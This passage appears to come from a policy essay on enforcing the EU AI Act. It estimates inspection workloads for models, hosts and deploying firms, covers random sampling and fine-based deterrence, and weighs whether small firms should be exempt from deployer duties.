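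The answer depends heavily on what they count.

| What the inspectors check | Number | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every model on the hub | 2.96 million | 1,579 years |
| The most-downloaded 1.5 per cent | 44,400 | 24 years |
| The accounts behind those models, at 12 models each | 3,700 | 2 years |
| Commercial hosts of open models | About 100 | Under 3 weeks |
| EU firms with ten or more employees that use AI | About 300,000 | 160 years |
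| The tenth of those firms with a high-risk use | 30,000 | 16 years |
| The same 30,000 firms, by letter at 4 hours each | 30,000 | 1.6 years |

The figure of 12 models per account comes from the celebrity models on Civitai and may not be right for Hugging Face. An account with many models would take longer than 40 hours to check. The number of firms comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, which found that 20 per cent of about 1.5 million firms used AI in 2025. The share with high-risk uses is roughly the middle of the Commission's original estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk.

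Checking organisations instead of models therefore helps a great deal with hosts and uploaders, but makes the job much bigger if it covers every firm that uses AI. Those firms are spread across 27 countries. If each country had 50 inspectors, the total of 1,350 could visit all 300,000 in about six years and the 30,000 in about seven months. In American aviation, each inspector of airlines and other downstream firms covers only about five certificate holders.

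Random checks can show how widespread a problem is without a full pass. To estimate the share of firms breaking a rule to within e, with 95 per cent confidence, an authority needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

checks, where p is the true share. The hardest case is p = 0.5, and for a margin of 5 percentage points it requires about 385 checks, a fifth of the inspectors' year. The number is almost the same for 30,000 firms as for 300,000. A yearly sample of this kind would also provide better evidence than surveys in which firms describe their own behaviour.

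Random checks are weaker as a deterrent. With 1,875 checks among 30,000 firms, each firm has a one in 16 chance of a visit in a year. If a firm saves €10,000 a year by ignoring its duties, the fine would have to exceed €160,000 to outweigh the saving on average. But the AI Act limits a small firm's fine for breaching these duties to 3 per cent of its turnover, or €60,000 for a firm with sales of €2 million. To deter that firm, the chance of a check would have to rise to one in six. Fifty inspectors could maintain that rate for only about 11,000 firms, so they should concentrate visits on the sectors where the sample finds the most violations.

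Automation helps most with inspecting models. If each test took ten minutes, ten machines could test the 44,400 popular models in a month to see whether they refuse harmful requests. If 5 per cent failed, inspectors could examine those 2,220 by hand in about 14 months. Software could also visit company websites to check whether their chatbots disclose that they are AI, but it can't easily detect whether a bank employee who is supposed to review loan decisions simply approves them all.

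### Small firms

Legislators have to choose between burdening thousands of small firms and leaving their customers and job applicants with less protection. The best argument for exempting small firms is that compliance takes the same amount of work whatever the firm's size. If learning and documenting the rules takes 100 hours, that is about 0.6 per cent of a year's work for a company of ten people and 0.006 per cent for a company of 1,000. The small company also can't repair the model, and may only be able to repeat what its supplier, which knows more about the risks, says about it. Some small firms would give up useful software rather than comply.

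The EU has partly accepted this argument. In the Omnibus, it acknowledges that late technical standards and slow national preparations made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Omnibus also replaces a duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI with a duty to support their learning, partly because the stricter rule burdened smaller firms. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers them mostly cosmetic. In this view, the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems, and the EU has only gained time.

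One argument for including small firms is that a biased hiring tool does an applicant the same harm at a company of ten as at a company of 10,000. Most EU companies are small or medium-sized, so exempting them would leave out most employers. A large company could also hand its riskiest decisions to a small contractor to avoid the rules. Only the deployer knows who reads the system's recommendations, what data staff enter and when something has gone wrong.

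The second argument is stronger for the simple duties, such as naming a reviewer, telling people about the system, keeping logs and stopping when something goes wrong. A small firm can do these things without evaluating the model, and an inspector can check much of this by letter. Duties to test the model should fall on whoever supplies the finished product. The Omnibus also requires the AI Office to produce a questionnaire that helps deployers assess effects on people's rights, which should save small firms some legal fees.

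This division no longer works when a small firm builds its own high-risk system from an open-weight model. The firm becomes the supplier, and Article 25 requires a written agreement with whoever provided the model, specifying the information and technical help the firm needs. The article exempts many free, open-source tools from this requirement, but not general-purpose models. A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on downloaded weights has no obvious way to get a foreign developer to sign. It would usually do better to buy a finished product that the seller has already tested, though it would lose some of the independence that makes open models attractive.
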